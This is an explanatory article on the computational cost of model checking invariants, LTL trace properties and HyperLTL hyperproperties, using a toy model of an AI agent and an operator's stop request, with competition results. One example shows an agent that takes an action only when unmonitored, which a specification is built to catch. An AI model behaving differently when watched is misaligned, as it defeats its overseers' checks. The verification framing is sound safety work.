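# The computational cost of verifying invariants, trace properties and hyperproperties

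## What are states, traces and sets of traces, and how is the cost of checking them measured?

Formal verification uses mathematical methods to establish whether a system meets a specification, which is a precise statement of how the system should behave. In model checking, one of its main branches, a computer program searches a finite model of the system for a violation of the specification. If the search is complete and finds none, the specification holds on every run of the model, including runs that testers might miss. Engineers use model checking on circuits, communication protocols and control software.

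The time and memory needed for the search depend on the size of the model and the kind of specification. Some specifications concern single states ("the pressure never exceeds the limit"). Others concern whole runs ("every request eventually gets an answer") or relations between runs ("nobody can work out the secret input from the public output"). Computer scientists know fairly exactly how much time or memory each kind takes in the worst case, and the differences are very large.

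These time and memory requirements matter for guaranteed-safe AI, a family of research proposals that would apply formal verification to advanced AI systems. Such a system has a world model, which describes what may happen, a safety specification, which states what must hold, and a verifier, which establishes that the specification holds in the world model. Ideally, the verifier also produces a certificate, such as a proof, that a separate checker can use to confirm the result without repeating the search. The proposals require rich world models and demanding specifications, including human control. If the verifier needs more time or memory than any computer can supply, there is no guarantee, however sound the rest of the design is, and the developers must shrink the model, weaken the specification or accept less than a proof.

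### Models, states and traces

The usual finite model is the Kripke structure. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) defines it by five components: a set of states, an initial state, a transition function that gives each state its possible successors, a set of atomic propositions (basic facts that are either true or false), and a labelling that lists the facts true in each state. Every state must have at least one successor, so that every run continues forever. A system that halts fits the definition if its last state repeats.

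A path is an infinite sequence of states that starts at the initial state and follows the transitions. A trace is the sequence of labels an observer could write down along a path, one for each moment. A state is reachable if some path passes through it.

Even a model with two states has infinitely many traces if it can move freely between them, so no verifier can check the traces one at a time. Model-checking algorithms instead work on the finite graph of states.

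The running example is a small model of an AI agent and an operator who may ask it to stop. The model has six Boolean variables, each true or false at any moment.

| Variable | Meaning when true |
|---|---|
| r | the operator requests a stop |
| s | the agent has stopped |
| c | stop channel connected |
| m | agent under monitoring |
| a | the agent takes a certain action |
| e | a certain outside event occurs |

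A state of this stop-request model is one setting of all six variables, so there are at most 2^6 = 64 states. The variables are also the atomic propositions, so a trace records the whole state at each moment. The designer chooses the transitions and might include the rule that if r and c are both true now, s is true at the next moment.

### Invariants, trace properties and hyperproperties

An invariant is a condition that must hold in every reachable state. To show a violation, a verifier needs to find one state where the condition fails and a way to reach it.

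A trace property is a condition that each trace satisfies or violates on its own. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, define it as the set of traces that meet the condition, and a system satisfies the property if all its traces belong to that set. One of their examples is the policy that a program may not write to the network after reading from a file. This policy depends on the order of events, since each act is allowed by itself, but the record of a single run is enough to tell whether that run broke it.

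The two basic kinds of trace property are safety and liveness. A safety property rules out something bad, and every violation can be detected from a finite prefix of the trace. A liveness property requires something good to happen eventually, such as a reply, and no finite prefix can refute it because the reply might still come. Every trace property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

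Some policies cannot be checked one run at a time. Clarkson and Schneider consider a service agreement on response times. If the mean response time within each run must stay below one second, a checker can judge each run separately. If the limit applies to the mean over all runs, whether a slow run is acceptable depends on how fast the others are. Noninterference, a classic confidentiality policy, also involves more than one run. It requires that the actions of users with high clearances not affect what users with low clearances see. To judge a run in which a high user was active, a checker must determine whether the system also has a run in which the high user did nothing and the low users saw the same things.

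Clarkson and Schneider introduced hyperproperties for such policies. A hyperproperty is a condition on a system's whole set of traces, defined formally as a set of sets of traces. Each member is the complete behaviour of one system that the policy allows, and a system satisfies the hyperproperty if its own set of traces is a member. Every trace property has an equivalent hyperproperty, which consists of all subsets of the trace property's set of traces. Hyperproperties therefore include trace properties as a simple case, just as trace properties include invariants.

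### LTL and HyperLTL

A verifier needs specifications in a formal language. For trace properties a standard choice is linear temporal logic (LTL), which the computer scientist Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977. An LTL formula is true or false at a given position of a given trace. It combines atomic propositions with the ordinary connectives (¬ for "not", ∧ for "and", → for "implies", ↔ for "has the same truth value as") and with operators that refer to later positions:

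- φ until ψ is true at position i if ψ is true at some position k, equal to i or later, and φ is true at every position from i up to but not including k.
- F φ ("eventually φ") is true at i if φ is true at i or at some later position.
- G φ ("always φ") is true at i if φ is true at i and at every later position.
- φ W ψ ("φ weak until ψ") is true at i if φ until ψ is true there, or if φ stays true for ever and ψ never has to happen.

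"Until" is usually written U, which is also the name of one of the example formulas below. LTL also has a "next" operator, but none of the examples use it. A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at position 0, and a model satisfies a formula if all the model's traces do.

An LTL formula is therefore implicitly quantified over all traces, and it can describe only one trace at a time. *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* (Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2014) removed that limit with HyperLTL. A HyperLTL formula starts with a list of quantifiers, each either ∀π ("for all traces π") or ∃π ("there exists a trace π"), followed by an LTL formula in which every proposition is labelled with a trace variable. For example, r_π means that r is true on trace π, and r_π ↔ r_π' means that π and π' agree on r. Both quantifiers range over the traces of the model. The traces advance in step,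 so the formula always compares them at the same position, and two trace variables may refer to the same trace.

An alternation is a switch between "for all" and "there exists" in a formula's quantifiers, and k is the number of alternations. A formula with the quantifiers ∀π∀π' has k = 0, and one with ∀π∃π' has k = 1.

Five specifications of the stop-request model illustrate the range.

| Name | Formula | In words |
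|---|---|---|
| I | G c | In every reachable state, the stop channel has its connection. |
| T | G(r → F s) | Whenever the operator requests a stop, the agent has stopped at that moment or stops later. |
| B | (not an LTL formula) | From every reachable state, the model can still reach a state in which the agent has stopped. |
| U | ∀π∀π'. (a_π ↔ a_π') W ¬(r_π ↔ r_π') | On any two traces, the agent acts alike at least until the operator's requests differ. |
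| E | ∀π∃π'. G(e_π ↔ e_π') ∧ F ¬(s_π ↔ s_π') | For every trace there is another with the same outside events throughout, such that at some moment the agent has stopped on one of the two and not on the other. |

I is an invariant and T is a liveness property, which is a kind of trace property. The designer's rule above connects them. If a request over a working channel always produces a stop at the next moment, and the channel always works, then T follows from I. B concerns the choices that remain open at each state. LTL and HyperLTL have no quantifier that can start from a state in the middle of a run, so B belongs to another family of logics, called branching-time logics.

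U requires the agent's action to be determined by the operator's requests so far, including the present one. Changes in monitoring and outside events therefore cannot affect what the agent does. Finkbeiner gives a slightly stricter formula for this kind of independence, which requires outputs to agree up to and including the step where the inputs first differ. An agent bound by that formula could react to a request only from the next step on.

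E means that outside events alone never determine when the agent stops. Something else in the model must also be able to affect when it stops, though this need not be the operator.

All five are weaker than they may look. I holds in a model where the channel works very well but the agent ignores every message it receives. T sets no deadline, and it holds if the operator never asks for anything. B requires that a path to a stop exists, but the agent may never take it. U holds for an agent that does the same thing whatever the operator wants.

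### Why one trace is not enough for U

The table shows two traces of the stop-request model, p and q. Each cell lists the variables that are true at that position; all others are false.

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace p | c | c, m | c, m |
| Trace q | c | c, a | c, a |

On p, the agent is monitored from position 1 and does not take action a. On q, the agent is not monitored and takes a. The operator never requests a stop on either.

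A model whose only trace is p satisfies U, because both quantifiers range over p alone and p agrees with itself. A model whose only trace is q satisfies U for the same reason. A three-state model that starts with c alone and can continue along either trace has the set of traces {p, q}. It violates U because the two traces have the same requests at every position but different actions at position 1. This agent behaves differently with and without monitoring, although neither trace contains anything wrong on its own.

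The traces p and q form four sets: the empty set, {p}, {q} and {p, q}. There are therefore four trace properties over these two traces, and 2^4 = 16 hyperproperties. U corresponds to the hyperproperty that contains the empty set, {p} and {q} but not {p, q}. No trace property can match it, because one that accepts the models {p} and {q} must count both p and q as good traces, and so must also accept {p, q}.

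Clarkson and Schneider show why the difference matters in practice by considering refinement, which starts from a loose description of a system and removes possible behaviours step by step. Removing traces can never break a trace property, because the remaining traces all satisfied it before, but it can break a hyperproperty. Their example is a system that may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. Both outputs are possible whatever the secret is, so the set of possible outputs reveals nothing about it. If refinement removes the two constant options, the system outputs the secret every time.

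If U holds of a model, it still holds after refinement, because every pair of traces in the smaller model was already in the larger one. E can fail after refinement, because refinement can remove the partner that some trace needs. B can also fail. Suppose a model lets the agent run for ever but offers a transition to a stop at every step. B is true of this model but becomes false if a designer deletes those transitions, even though the trace on which the agent runs for ever is unchanged. An engineer who has verified E or B on a model therefore has to check it again after each refinement.

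### Explicit and succinct models

The work a computer does to check a model is measured as a function of the length of its input, and the same model can have a long or a short description. An explicit model lists all states and transitions. For the stop-request model, the list has up to 64 states and 64 × 64 = 4,096 transitions. A succinct model consists of n Boolean variables, an initial state and a transition formula, which states how the present values of the variables constrain the next ones. The designer's rule about r, c and s is part of such a formula and fits on one line.

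The choice between an explicit and a succinct model hardly matters with six variables. But thirty variables allow about a billion states, and 300 allow roughly 2 × 10^90, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Yet a circuit with 300 one-bit memory cells is small. An algorithm that visits each state once takes time proportional to the length of an explicit model, but on a succinct model it may take time exponential in n. Whether a problem is "easy" or "hard" therefore depends on which kind of model the input contains, and a complexity bound for explicit models can make a problem look far easier than engineers would find it in practice.

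The input consists of a model and a formula. System complexity is how the time or memory needed for checking grows with the model when the formula is fixed, and formula complexity is how it grows with the formula when the model is fixed. Researchers separate the two because models and formulas differ so much in size. T takes only a few symbols to write, whether the model has 64 states or 64 million. Finkbeiner's table for checking HyperLTL formulas gives system complexities for explicit models, so it shows growth with the size of the Kripke structure but not with the length of the formula.

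### Complexity classes

A complexity class is the set of problems that a computer can solve within a certain limit on time or memory. The limit is a function of the input length n and must hold for every input of that length. Some classes are defined using a nondeterministic machine, an imaginary computer that can make guesses and answers "yes" if at least one sequence of guesses leads to "yes".

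A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class, meaning some algorithm solves it within the class's limit, and if every problem in the class can be translated into it with little computation. A much better algorithm for a complete problem would therefore give a much better algorithm for every problem in the class. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other, in the blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026). Nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying all the groups of 300. The general version of this problem is complete for the class NP, as are tens of thousands of others, such as three-colouring a map, so either all of them have fast algorithms or none does.

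The table lists the classes that matter for verification, from the smallest to the largest.

| Class | Limit | A complete problem |
|---|---|---|
| NL | memory proportional to log n, on a nondeterministic machine | Does a directed graph have a path from one given point to another? |
| P | time polynomial in n (such as n² or n³) | What is the output of a given Boolean circuit on a given input? |
| NP | polynomial time on a nondeterministic machine; equivalently, every "yes" has a short proof that is quick to check | Can some choice of values make a given Boolean formula true? |
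| PSPACE | memory polynomial in n, with no limit on time | Does any trace at all satisfy a given LTL formula? |
| EXPSPACE | memory exponential in a polynomial of n | Does any set of traces satisfy a given HyperLTL formula whose "there exists" quantifiers all come before its "for all" quantifiers? |
| k-EXPSPACE | memory given by a tower of k exponentials over a polynomial of n | Does a given machine with that much memory accept a given input? |
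| TOWER | a tower of exponentials whose height itself grows with n | Do two given regular expressions with complement ("everything except") describe the same words? |

EXPSPACE is the same as 1-EXPSPACE, and by convention PSPACE is 0-EXPSPACE. Towers of exponentials grow very quickly. Starting from 6, one exponential gives 2^6 = 64, two give 2^64, or about 1.8 × 10^19, and three give a number with more than 5 × 10^18 digits. TOWER-complete problems are nonelementary, meaning that no tower of fixed height bounds the time or space they need on all inputs.

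Each class contains those above it in the table. NL lies within P because a machine with logarithmic memory has only polynomially many configurations, and a polynomial-time search can cover them all. NP lies within PSPACE because a machine can try the candidate proofs one after another and reuse the same memory for each.

The space hierarchy theorem shows that substantially more memory always allows a computer to solve problems that it could not solve before. The proof constructs a machine that simulates every machine with less memory and then gives the opposite answer. It follows that PSPACE is strictly smaller than EXPSPACE, that each k-EXPSPACE is strictly smaller than the next, and that TOWER is larger than all of them. An EXPSPACE-complete problem therefore has no polynomial-time algorithm, whether or not P equals NP.

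The theorem also separates NL from PSPACE, so at least one of the steps from NL to P, from P to NP and from NP to PSPACE must be a real increase. Complexity theorists believe that all three are, but they have not proved it for any of them. PSPACE-completeness therefore rules out a polynomial-time algorithm only if P and PSPACE differ.

Such beliefs can turn out to be wrong. The exponential time hypothesis, a stronger conjecture than P ≠ NP, is that every algorithm for the NP-complete problem 3-SAT takes time 2^(cn) for some constant c > 0, where n is the number of variables. In October 2026 OpenAI announced a computer-checked proof that the hypothesis is false. The new algorithm, which Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026), is faster than 2^(cn) for every such c but still much slower than polynomial time, so P and NP may still differ. In *I’ve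 been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), the complexity theorist Aaronson reported that the refutation lowered his confidence that P ≠ NP from 97% to 95%, and that he raised it to 96% in November when AI systems proved an algebraic analogue of the conjecture.

Fortnow, in the Computational Complexity post of December 2026, also believes that P and NP differ and does not expect to see a proof in his lifetime. He adds that a proof would not make SAT solvers, the programs that search for satisfying values of Boolean formulas, any less useful on the formulas people care about. Likewise, for every class in the table, a tool can do well on most of the models engineers give it despite the worst-case bound.

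## What does it cost to rule out bad states, and how much more to check whole traces?

To check I, which requires the stop channel to work in every reachable state, a verifier looks for a reachable state in which c is false. In an explicit model, this is a graph search. The program marks the initial state, then its successors, then their successors, until it meets a bad state or has nothing left to mark. It handles each state and transition at most once, so the time is proportional to the length of the list. If the search ends without finding a bad state, I holds. Otherwise, the path to the bad state is a counterexample that an engineer can study.

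The marks take one bit per state, but in principle much less memory is enough. Vardi, in *An Automata-Theoretic Approach to Linear Temporal Logic*, describes a nondeterministic machine that guesses a path one state at a time, checking each transition and then discarding the old state. It holds only two states at once, and naming one of N states takes about log N bits. Reachability in a graph is complete for NL, the smallest class in the table above. Invariant checking is the complement of reachability, because the invariant holds exactly when no path leads to a bad state. It is also NL-complete, because Neil Immerman and Róbert Szelepcsényi proved in the late 1980s that NL contains the complement of every problem in it.

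### Six, twenty and a hundred variables

The time and memory needed change when the input is a succinct model. The table assumes that every setting of the variables is reachable and that the program keeps one bit per state and visits a billion states per second.

| Variables | States | Memory for the marks | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 64 | 8 bytes | less than a millionth of a second |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 128 kilobytes | about a thousandth of a second |
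| 100 | 1.3 × 10^30 | 1.6 × 10^29 bytes | 40 trillion years |

With 100 variables, a state is 100 bits long, so Vardi's guessing machine needs only about 300 bits to store two states and a step counter. Real computers cannot guess, but Walter Savitch proved that a program can do without the guesses if it uses the square of the memory. To check whether a path of at most 2^100 steps leads from one state to another, the program tries every state as a possible midpoint and checks each half in the same way, with a limit of 2^99 steps. The halving goes 100 levels deep and each level stores a few hundred bits, so the whole computation fits in a few kilobytes. However, each level multiplies the work by 2 × 2^100, so the program would take about 2^10,100 steps, far too many to be practical.

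So invariant checking on succinct models is in PSPACE. It is also PSPACE-complete, because a succinct model can encode any machine with polynomial memory. The model has one variable for each bit of that memory, plus a few more for the machine's control state and position. One line of the transition formula can describe how a bit changes in a step, so the formula stays short. If the bad states are those where the machine has accepted its input, the invariant holds exactly when the machine never accepts.

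Model checkers can save memory by storing sets of states in compressed form. A binary decision diagram (BDD), for example, represents a set of states as a graph of yes-or-no tests on the variables. The set of all states in which c is true needs a single test, whether the model has six variables or a hundred. Other sets compress badly, and this problem is not limited to BDDs. Assuming an unproved separation of complexity classes, *The size of BDDs and other data structures* proves that no format in which a program can quickly check whether a given state belongs to the set can keep the sets that model checking needs to polynomial size for all models and formulas. Such an assumption is necessary because, if P were equal to PSPACE, the model and the formula would themselves be a compact format with a quick check.

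### Inductive invariants

A verifier can sometimes prove an invariant without exploring the reachable states at all, by finding a condition that the transitions preserve. An inductive invariant for I is a condition J with three features:

- J holds in the initial state.
- If J holds in a state, it holds in all the state's successors.
- Every state in which J holds also satisfies c.

The first two make J true in every reachable state, and the third then gives I.

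Suppose only c is true at the start, and the designer of the stop-request model adds two rules. The channel keeps working unless the agent has just taken action a without monitoring, and at every later position the agent takes a only under monitoring. I holds in this model, but c is not inductive, because a state where c and a are true and m is false satisfies c, yet the channel may fail in the next state. No run reaches that state, and the stronger condition c ∧ (a → m) excludes it. This condition is inductive. It holds at the start because c is true and a is false, and whenever it holds at one position, the first rule keeps c true at the next and the second keeps a → m true.

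Each of the three checks involves at most two neighbouring states. A SAT solver can do them by searching for a violation. For a model with 100 variables, the largest of the three formulas has 200 variables, 100 for the present state and 100 for the next. The SAT problem is NP-complete, so this can still be hard, but the solver never has to follow a path of 2^100 steps. Anyone who doubts the verdict can repeat the three checks with a different solver, so an inductive invariant is a certificate in the sense that guaranteed-safe AI requires.

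Every true invariant can be proved by an inductive one, because the set of reachable states is inductive, but the inductive invariant may be too long to write down. If every true invariant had an inductive invariant of polynomial length, a nondeterministic machine could guess it and check it with a SAT solver. All of PSPACE would then lie within the level of the polynomial hierarchy just above NP, which few complexity theorists think likely. If they are right, some models have true invariants that no short inductive invariant can prove.

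Finding J is the hard part. In 2011 Aaron Bradley published an algorithm for finding it called IC3, which other researchers developed further under the name property-directed reachability (PDR). IC3 keeps a list of conditions F₀, F₁, F₂, … F₀ describes the initial state, and each later Fᵢ holds in every state the model can reach within i steps, and possibly in others.

In the example, F₁ begins as just c. IC3 queries a SAT solver for a state that satisfies F₁ and has a successor without c. The solver returns, for example, the state in which only a, c and e are true. IC3 then checks whether the model can get to this state in one step from the start. The second rule forbids it because of the values of a and m alone, so IC3 can exclude every state with a true and m false, whatever the values of the other four variables, by adding the clause "not a, or m" to F₁. Now no state in F₁ has a bad successor.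 IC3 opens F₂ and tries to carry the clauses forward. Both c and the new clause carry over, so F₁ and F₂ are the same, and F₁ is the inductive invariant from before. If the model had been able to reach the state the solver returned, IC3 would have traced the chain of predecessors back to the start and reported a counterexample.

The speed comes from the step that drops irrelevant variables. In the example, one clause removes 16 of the 64 states. In a model with 100 variables, the same clause would remove about 3 × 10^29 states and take the solver little more work. On some models IC3 may need exponentially many clauses, as the PSPACE bound suggests. Researchers are still improving the method. The *Proceedings of the 26th Conference on Formal Methods in Computer-Aided Design*, edited by Dutertre and Könighofer (2026), contain papers on a certificate-aware version and on ways to run PDR in parallel.

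### Checking T step by step

T, which requires every request to lead to a stop, is a liveness property, so no finite path can refute it. A counterexample has to be an infinite trace, and a verifier needs a finite way to find one. The usual way is to translate the formula into an automaton. Esparza, Kupferman and Vardi's *Verification* describes the general plan as reducing questions about temporal logic to standard questions about automata, such as whether an automaton accepts any input.

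The first step is to negate the formula. The negation of T is F(r ∧ G ¬s), which means that at some moment the operator requests a stop and from then on the agent never stops. As Katoen (2007) explains in *Complexity and Correctness of LTL Model Checking*, a model satisfies a formula if all its traces do, which is the same as having no trace that satisfies the negation. Negating the formula adds only one symbol, whereas converting a finished automaton into one that accepts exactly the sequences it rejected can make it exponentially larger.

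Next, the verifier translates the negated formula into a Büchi automaton. This is a finite automaton that reads infinite sequences, and it accepts a sequence if some run on it visits an accepting state infinitely often. For the negation of T two states are enough:

| State | While reading | The automaton may |
|---|---|---|
| wait (initial) | anything | stay in "wait" |
| wait | r true, s false | move to "alarm" |
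| alarm (accepting) | s false | stay in "alarm" |

The state "alarm" has no move for a position where s is true, so a run that enters it too early cannot continue past the next stop. The automaton is nondeterministic because, on reading a request, it can either stay in its current state or move to "alarm". Moving amounts to guessing that this request will never get its stop.

The guess is unavoidable, because Vardi proves that no deterministic Büchi automaton accepts exactly the infinite sequences of 0s and 1s that contain only finitely many 0s. If 0 stands for a stop and 1 for a request without a stop, these are the sequences that violate T. Suppose a deterministic automaton did accept exactly these sequences. It accepts 1111…, so after some number of 1s it is in an accepting state. If a 0 and then only 1s follow, the sequence still has finitely many 0s, so the automaton must reach an accepting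 state again. The same is true after each further 0. Since the automaton has only finitely many states, it eventually visits the same accepting state twice with a 0 in between. Repeating that stretch forever gives an accepted sequence with infinitely many 0s, a contradiction. Guessing does no harm in a search that needs only one bad trace, but it causes trouble when a verifier has to calculate probabilities.

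For an arbitrary formula, each state of the automaton is a set of subformulas that must be true of the rest of the trace. The translation uses the rule that "φ until ψ" is true now if ψ is true now, or if φ is true now and "φ until ψ" is true at the next position. This rule alone would let a run postpone ψ forever, so the accepting states are chosen so that a run can visit them infinitely often only if every postponed ψ eventually becomes true. A formula of length |φ| has about |φ| subformulas, so there are at most 2^O(|φ|) sets of them. The automaton for T has far fewer states than this.

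The third step combines the model and the automaton into a product. Each product state pairs a model state with an automaton state, and the two move together as the automaton reads the labels of the model's states. The stop-request model has at most 64 states, so its product with the automaton has at most 128. Every infinite path through the product that visits "alarm" infinitely often is a trace that violates T.

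The last step is to search for such a path. Vardi shows that one exists exactly when some accepting product state is reachable from the start and also reachable from itself. Any infinite accepting run must return to some accepting state, because there are only finitely many. Conversely, a path to an accepting state and a loop back to it give an infinite accepting run, since the loop can be repeated forever. So if a finite model violates an LTL formula, it has a counterexample in the shape of a lasso, with a finite stem followed by a loop.

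In one version of the stop-request model, a request over a working channel brings a stop at the next moment, but the channel can fail. In one trace, only c is true at position 0. At position 1 all six variables are false, because the channel has failed. At position 2 the operator requests a stop, and from position 3 onwards all six variables are false. The automaton waits until position 2, moves to "alarm" on reading the request, and stays there. The stem is the first three positions, and the loop is the single state in which all six variables are false.

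A depth-first search can find all the loops of the product in time proportional to its size, by dividing the graph into groups of states that can all reach one another. Godefroid and Holzmann (1993), in *On the Verification of Temporal Properties*, point out that safety properties need only a search for reachable states. For liveness, they present a search that uses less memory than Robert Tarjan's classical algorithm and takes no more time, in order of magnitude. On an explicit model, going from I to T roughly doubles the number of states and requires a somewhat more careful search.

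### Where the exponential sits

Three results from the 1980s settled the complexity of LTL model checking. A. Prasad Sistla and Edmund Clarke proved that the problem is PSPACE-complete, a result that *The Complexity of Propositional Linear Temporal Logics in Simple Cases* (Demri and Schnoebelen, 2002) describes as well known. In 1985 Orna Lichtenstein and Amir Pnueli gave an algorithm that runs in time exponential in the size of the formula but only linear in the size of the model. In 1986 Vardi and Pierre Wolper introduced the automata-based method, which explains both results.

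Building the automaton takes time exponential in |φ|, and the search takes time proportional to the size of the model multiplied by the size of the automaton, according to lecture slides from RWTH Aachen. The total is |K| × 2^O(|φ|), where |K| is the number of states and transitions in the model. Kupferman, Vardi and Wolper (2000), in *An Automata-Theoretic Approach to Branching-Time Model Checking*, prove the same bound for CTL*, a larger logic that contains LTL. Doubling the model doubles the bound, while doubling the formula squares the factor 2^O(|φ|). Lichtenstein and Pnueli argued that this is acceptable because specifications are usually short and models are large.

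A formula can be hard to check because it can place many conditions on a single trace. Katoen (2019) illustrates this with the Hamiltonian path problem of deciding whether some route through a graph visits every point exactly once. The graph becomes a model with one state per point, each with its own proposition, and a final state where a finished route can stay forever. The formula is true of a trace when each point's proposition holds at exactly one position. A route exists exactly when some trace of the model satisfies the formula, which means that the model violates the formula's negation. The problem is NP-complete, but all the difficulty comes from the formula, which grows with the number of points, and the same search is easy when the formula is fixed.

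PSPACE-hardness follows from a similar idea, using a simple model that can produce every possible sequence of symbols. For a machine with polynomial memory, we can write a polynomial-length formula that is true of exactly the sequences that encode the machine's correct, accepting computations. The model then has a trace that satisfies the formula exactly when the machine accepts.

If the formula is fixed, LTL model checking on explicit models is in NL, just like invariant checking. The machine guesses a path through the product to an accepting state, remembers that state, and keeps guessing until it returns to it. Vardi notes that it only has to hold three states in memory. It never needs the complete automaton because it can compute each state when it reaches it, which is called on-the-fly construction.

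The same technique works for succinct models. A state of a model with n variables is n bits long, and a state of the automaton takes about one bit per subformula. The guessing machine therefore needs a small multiple of n + |φ| bits, so by Savitch's theorem an ordinary computer needs only polynomial memory. Kupferman and colleagues check concurrent programs in memory polynomial in the length of the program's description, while standard bottom-up algorithms need memory on the order of the list of states, which is exponentially larger.

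| Question | Explicit model, fixed formula | Explicit model, formula in the input | Succinct model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does an invariant hold? | NL-complete | NL-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Does an LTL formula hold? | NL-complete | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |

On a succinct model, then, checking invariants and checking LTL formulas are in the same complexity class. Even the simplest invariant check involves the exponential that comes from the model's variables, and an LTL formula adds more variables of the same sort. The world models of guaranteed-safe AI would have to be succinct, since nobody could list their states. For such a model, checking I instead of T would not take the problem out of PSPACE. Removing variables from the model is a more promising way to save time.

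### Turning trace properties into invariants

Because both problems are in the same complexity class, a program can translate LTL questions into invariant questions with little computation. Engineers use two such translations, both simple enough to build into a circuit.

For safety properties, the translation is a monitor, a small automaton that runs beside the model and records the relevant facts about the past. Clarkson and Schneider's policy against writing to the network after reading a file needs one extra variable, which becomes true at the first read and stays true. A state is bad if this variable is true and the program is writing to the network. This turns the policy about the order of events into an invariant of a slightly larger model. T itself is not a safety property, but a version with a deadline is. If the agent must stop within a million steps of a request, the monitor counts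 the steps since the oldest request that has not yet been followed by a stop, which takes about 20 variables.

Other properties need larger monitors. Suppose the agent must be in a stopped state exactly 1,000 steps after each request. A deterministic monitor has to record which of the last 1,000 positions had a request, which takes 1,000 variables and up to 2^1000 monitor states. Vardi proves the corresponding lower bound for finite words, showing that a deterministic automaton needs at least 2^n states to recognise words with a certain letter n places from the end, whereas a nondeterministic one needs only n + 1. A model checker can use a nondeterministic monitor because it only has to find one violation. The monitor guesses which request will lead to the violation and counts steps from there, which takes only about ten variables.

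*Circuit-Based Program Verification* (2026), which uses circuits as an intermediate form for checking C programs, describes the standard way to encode a safety property. A predicate called "bad" is true for the states and inputs that violate the property, and one output of the circuit signals when it is true. The equivalent for C programs is the requirement that the program never call a function named reach_error(). In both cases the model checker only has to decide reachability.

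For liveness, the hardware encoding in *Circuit-Based Program Verification* uses "justice constraints", and a counterexample is an infinite path on which each constraint is true infinitely often. Finding one is the same search for an accepting loop as before. In 2002 Armin Biere, Cyrille Artho and Viktor Schuppan showed how to turn this into a search for a single bad state by extending the model to save a state and detect when it recurs.

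The construction adds a second copy of all the variables and two flags. The enlarged model may save its current state in the copy once, at any moment, and the first flag records that it has done so. The second flag becomes true if the model visits an accepting state from then on. A state of the enlarged model is bad if both flags are true and the current state equals the saved one after at least one further step. The model has then completed a loop through an accepting state. A bad state is reachable exactly when the original product has an accepting lasso.

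In the example with the failed channel, the model can save its state at position 3, when all six variables are false and the automaton is in "alarm". The model is in the same state at position 4, so the search ends with a finite path of five positions that represents an infinite trace.

The translation adds a copy of every variable and two further variables. The product of the stop-request model and the automaton for T has seven variables, six from the model and one for the automaton, so the enlarged model has 7 + 7 + 2 = 16, and the number of possible states rises from 128 to 65,536. If the original model had 100 variables, the total would be 204. The translation is a poor choice for a program that lists states, because it roughly squares the number of states, and a depth-first search would have found the loop in linear time without it. It is often reasonable for a SAT-based tool, because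 a solver's running time depends much more on the structure of a formula than on the number of settings of its variables, and the translation allows every algorithm for invariants, including IC3, to be used for liveness. An inductive invariant of the enlarged model is also a certificate for the original liveness property.

In 2012, Koen Claessen and Niklas Sörensson published a translation that avoids the copy. It counts visits to accepting states, and the tool checks whether the count can exceed some number k. If it cannot, no trace visits them infinitely often, so the property holds. Otherwise, the tool tries a larger k. In a finite model where the property holds, some k is large enough, but its size is not known in advance.

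### What the tools solve

The Hardware Model Checking Competition tests how these methods do on circuits. Preiner, Froleyks and Biere (2025), in *Hardware Model Checking Competition 2025*, give the results of the 13th edition, the most recent one with figures for both safety and liveness. Every tool had one hour per task on a machine with 16 cores and 120 gigabytes of memory. The tool rIC3 solved 274 (83%) of the 330 safety tasks whose models consist of single bits, proving that the property holds in 175 and finding a violation in 99. In the liveness track, nuXmv solved 220 (83%) of 264 tasks, with 113 proofs and 107 violations.

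The match is partly a coincidence, because the organisers chose the two sets of tasks differently. They removed safety tasks that every participant could solve within ten seconds, whereas the liveness tasks all come from the 2017 competition. The liveness track also had only one competitive entry. Super-Prove, an older tool that the organisers ran on both tracks for comparison, did worse on liveness, solving 182 of 264 tasks (69%) against 255 of 330 (77%) for safety. Even so, one tool settled more than four-fifths of the liveness tasks in an hour each, so liveness is not out of reach in practice.

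A second competition, the Model Checking Contest, allows a closer comparison because its tools answer both kinds of question about the same models. The models are Petri nets, a common way to describe concurrent systems, in which tokens move between places according to fixed rules. If the number of tokens per place has a fixed limit, reachability and LTL are both PSPACE-complete for these nets, as they are for succinct models. The 2026 contest had 1,953 model instances, including one with 130,004 places. For each instance the tools received 32 reachability formulas and 32 LTL formulas, for a total of 62,496 of each kind. *Model Checking Contest, Results for 2026* (Kordon, Dal Zilio and colleagues, 2026) reports that the tool TAPAAL answered 60,138 of the reachability formulas and 58,135 of the LTL formulas.

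| Competition | Question | Tool | Solved | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware 2025 | Safety, single bits | rIC3 | 274 of 330 | 83% |
| Hardware 2025 | Liveness, single bits | nuXmv | 220 of 264 | 83% |
| Hardware 2025 | Safety, bit vectors and arrays | Pono | 165 of 310 | 53% |
| Petri nets 2026 | Reachability | TAPAAL | 60,138 of 62,496 | 96% |
| Petri nets 2026 | LTL | TAPAAL | 58,135 of 62,496 | 93% |

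The gap of three percentage points fits the theory well, but it probably makes LTL look slightly easier to check than it is. The organisers needed more than 200,000 new formulas for the whole contest, far too many to write by hand, and automatically generated formulas may be easier to refute than those an engineer cares about.

The hardware competition also measured how much work certificates add. Since 2024, tools in the single-bit safety track have had to supply a certificate whenever they report that a property holds. The competition's published report (Biere, Froleyks and Preiner, 2025) describes each certificate as a circuit that must have an inductive property and be able to simulate the original circuit. A separate program checks both conditions with SAT solvers. In 2025, solving the single-bit tracks took 900 hours, while checking the results took 33 hours on far smaller machines.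 The checkers rejected 9 of 992 certificates and 23 of 833 counterexamples. Froleyks, Yu and colleagues studied the first year of the rule in *Introducing Certificates to the Hardware Model Checking Competition* and found that the certificates were compact and added little overhead. That year's winner outperformed the best earlier tool, which did not produce certificates.

The rules are looser for liveness. A tool must supply a counterexample if the property fails, but in 2025 a certificate for a property that holds was optional, and Biere and colleagues say only that future editions may require one. Users are therefore more likely to have to trust a verifier's report without a certificate when it says "T holds" than when it says "I holds", although finding the two answers takes a similar amount of computation.

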